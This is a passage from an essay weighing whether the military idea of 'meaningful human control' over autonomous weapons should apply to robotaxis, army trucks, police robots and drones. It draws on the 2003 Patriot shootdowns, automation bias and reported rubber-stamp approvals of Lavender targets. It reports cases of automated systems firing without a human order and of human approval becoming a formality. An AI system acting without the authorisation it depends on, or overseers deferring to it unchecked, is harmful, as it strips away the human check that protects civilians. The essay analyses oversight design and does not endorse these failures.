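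Militaries have better reasons for secrecy than taxi companies do, but those reasons do not justify withholding everything. If the Pentagon published the conditions in which a weapon mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, an enemy could park launchers among buses. Publishing how many weapons it had reviewed and how many waivers it had granted would carry much less risk. The April doctrine is unclassified, yet the public can read only the 2018 edition.

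### Why a taxi need not ask before it moves

Requiring approval for every manoeuvre would make driving slower and more dangerous. A robotaxi travelling at 30 miles an hour covers about 67 metres in the five seconds that an agent might take to answer a question, so it would hit some pedestrians if it needed permission to brake for them.

A more important difference than speed is what a machine can do when its classification of an object or person is uncertain. Speed can't be the whole explanation, because missiles are faster than taxis. A car should avoid everybody, so it rarely needs to identify them. If it mistakes a bin bag for a child and brakes gently, it loses a few seconds. A weapon has to distinguish a soldier from a civilian, and also from a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. It can always protect the person by not firing, but then it does not perform its function.

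The law of armed conflict also requires judgments that are hard to make in advance. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions and avoid civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Legislators can decide years ahead that cars must stop for school buses, but nobody can decide that early how much risk to civilians would be excessive in an attack on a bridge, because that depends on the bridge's military value at the time.

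Consent is another difference. Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, and other road users can vote, complain or sue. The target of an attack has none of these protections. Some critics add that a machine violates human dignity when it kills someone without understanding what a life is. An artillery shell doesn't understand this either, so the argument is unconvincing as an objection to the machine itself. It is stronger as a demand that a person first consider whether there is good reason to kill.

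Civilian autonomous vehicles sometimes need human permission to act. German law requires it before an automated vehicle breaks a traffic rule, and Waymo's cars sometimes waited for it at dark traffic signals. In both cases, a human decides whether to allow an exception to the normal rule. An attack is an exception to the much more basic rule against killing people, which helps explain why many states want human judgment before one.

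### When a person is too slow

The best reply from the military side is that defence can leave a crew only seconds to assess each threat. A missile that skims the sea at 300 metres a second and comes over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship will hit in 83 seconds, which is enough time for the crew to examine one radar track. If ten missiles arrive together, the crew has about eight seconds for each, or less than four if they fly at twice the speed of sound. People usually need longer than that to take in an ordinary traffic scene.

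The directive reflects this argument within limits. An autonomous weapon doesn't need the special senior review if it defends a base or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, provided an operator supervises it and it selects objects, not people, as targets. The important human decisions then come earlier, when a commander chooses where to switch the weapon on, for how long and against which targets.

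This justifies shooting at missiles, but not sending a drone to look for trucks for two hours, because no one on that mission has to decide in four seconds.

Another reply is that an enemy can disable a weapon that needs approval over a radio link by blocking the link. Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian drone, the V2U, that reportedly finds and attacks targets by itself where radio control is impossible. A commander can reduce this problem by selecting targets before launch, but some targets will appear afterwards, and a force that insists on human selection will miss them. Supporters of human control should admit this disadvantage, but they can still argue that human control is justified, particularly where civilians are nearby.

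The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because a machine feels no fear or anger and can risk its own destruction to be sure of a target. Nobody has yet demonstrated this in combat, but if it proved true, requiring human approval could lead to more civilian deaths. Robotaxi companies make the same argument about human drivers, but they have much better data. Waymo's cars drive the same streets week after week, and the police and hospitals usually learn of serious crashes. Data on a weapon come from exercises and from battles in which the enemy keeps changing tactics and nobody may be able to count the dead.

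### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March 2003, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radar missile, and the battery's crew shot it down, killing both men aboard. A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace.

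The board found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who co-wrote the 2015 paper with Horowitz, explains that the system had reported a ballistic missile and a commander ordered the launchers to be ready, but didn't order anyone to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired by itself once its launchers were ready.

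A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot batteries had engaged nine ballistic missiles during a period when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so few missiles among so many friendly aircraft, even an accurate classifier gives mostly false alarms. For example, a classifier that recognised all nine missiles but mistook one flight in a thousand for a missile would raise 50 alarms, 41 of them for friendly aircraft. These error rates are invented, and no single battery could detect every flight, but a crew with such a system should doubt most of its alarms, whereas the Patriot crews had learned to trust them.

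*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that it affected experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions did not reliably prevent it. Remote agents are susceptible to the same bias when their screen shows the vehicle's label for an object.

Time pressure affects both jobs too, but civilian companies can remove much more of it. The Patriot crew could not wait for better information. The car in Austin was already stationary, so any rush to answer came mainly from the design of the service.

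The two shootdowns need different remedies. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would have helped the Hornet because no person had decided to fire on it. People did decide to fire on the Tornado, so an extra button to approve the shot would probably have made no difference. They needed better information and more reason to doubt the computer.

A person's approval can become a formality even when no attack is under way. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, quoted intelligence officers who said they spent about 20 seconds on each person that a program called Lavender marked as a suspected militant in Gaza. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts must check targets independently. If the officers were right, a human authorised each strike but had little chance of catching a mistake. A remote assistant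 for a civilian vehicle can usually see within 20 seconds whether cones close a lane, but nobody can establish a stranger's role in an armed group that quickly from a screen.

### A truck, a police robot and a drone

The comparison so far has covered only weapons, but armies also move food and fuel. In October 2026, the US Army announced plans for autonomous units in several branches, including the one responsible for supplies, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to unarmed vehicles. A driverless army truck carrying blankets on a public road in Texas poses much the same problems as one of Aurora's trucks, and there is no reason to require a soldier to approve each lane change.

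War changes some of the truck's requirements. The enemy may jam its link and can lawfully attack it, and if it stops when it loses the connection, it could be ambushed and lose its load. The army might therefore program it to keep going where a civilian truck would pull over. If a crowd blocks the road and an officer orders the truck to push through, the officer is deciding to use force, but the directive still doesn't cover the truck because it is unarmed.

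Police departments are civilian agencies, but they can use robots to kill. In July 2016, police in Dallas used a remotely controlled robot to carry explosives to a gunman who had killed five officers, and the blast killed him. San Francisco's supervisors voted in late 2022 to let police use robots in a similar way, then reversed the decision a week later. The Pentagon's directive doesn't bind either city's police.

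Human judgment is at least as important when police use armed robots as it is on a battlefield. Soldiers may generally attack enemy fighters because of who they are, while police may generally kill only to stop a serious and immediate threat. Using a robot makes that threat harder to establish. An officer in the same room as a suspect may have to shoot in self-defence, but one operating a robot from behind a wall is not in danger and can usually wait, unless the suspect threatens somebody else.

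A civilian drone filming a concert for a news company can endanger many people. If a 5-kilogram drone falls from 50 metres, it reaches the ground with up to 2.5 kilojoules of energy, enough to kill. Requiring a person to approve each correction for the wind would not make anyone safer. As with delivery drones, the useful human decisions come before take-off, such as keeping the drone beside the crowd instead of above it. If someone attached a weapon to the same drone, a person would also have to decide whether to use it, though American law generally forbids civilians to fly armed drones.

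A machine's function, not its owner, therefore determines when it needs a person's approval. The police robot needs a human decision to use force, while the army's truck normally doesn't. The setting still affects which law applies and what the fallback is. For example, international law allows police to use tear gas against rioters but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare.

### Does the concept belong in transport?

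Calvert describes a proposal by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini that gives the human three roles in controlling a weapon: to act as a fail-safe, to be someone who can be held accountable, and to exercise moral agency. Some of these roles apply to transport better than others.

The fail-safe role transfers to civilian systems if the person has time to act. A remote agent can keep a stopped car still after a crash, but can't prevent a collision half a second away. Accountability also transfers, though Amoroso and Tamburrini's term for this role, "accountability attractor", is unfortunate because remote operators may be blamed for engineers' decisions. Moral agency transfers least, because most requests, such as checking whether a cabin is clean, involve no serious moral choice. Engineers and regulators should address important moral choices, such as how much risk to impose on cyclists,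 long before they reach an agent.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also propose three ways to limit a weapon, and each has a civilian counterpart. With "boxed autonomy", a person confines the weapon to set conditions, much as an operational design domain confines a robotaxi. With "denied autonomy", a person controls every critical event, as when a car waits for permission to cross the centre line. With "supervised autonomy", a person watches throughout and intervenes when necessary, which Waymo's agents do not do. Robotaxi companies rely mainly on boxed autonomy and add some denied autonomy.

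There are good reasons to leave the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate on weapons. Its force comes from the horror of a machine deciding to kill, a problem that a taxi waiting behind a van doesn't raise. "Control" also suggests somebody at the wheel. A legislator who took it literally might require a person to watch every car, although people are poor at watching machines that rarely fail. Engineers already have more exact tools, such as safety cases and limits on latency. States have argued for more than ten years without agreeing on what the phrase requires of a weapon, so it may be a poor basis for a traffic rule.

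Surgery offers some support for this view. Calvert reports that surgical robots usually copy the surgeon's movements directly, and the surgeon can override them at any time. Responsibility is clear there without a special theory, which becomes useful only when a machine makes choices after a person decides and before the decision takes effect.

Robotaxis do make such choices, and this is the best argument for the transfer. Latency limits and driving licences would not have revealed the problem in Austin, where a person in the United States gave a one-word answer to a stationary car. Article 36 had already identified this problem in the debate on weapons, with its example of a person pressing a button. Military researchers also recognised early that control is distributed. Merel Ekelhof, whose work Calvert cites, argued that people can control a weapon without a direct link to it, through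 the planning and decisions that precede its use. An engineer who words a question for a remote agent exercises control over the vehicle in the same way.

On balance, the military test of whether a human decision is meaningful also works well for civilian vehicles and robots, but the requirement for a human decision before each act does not. A robotaxi company should not have to get a person's approval for every turn. But if it relies on a person's approval to justify a dangerous manoeuvre, it should have to show that the person had enough time and information to refuse, and that the car would have obeyed a refusal.
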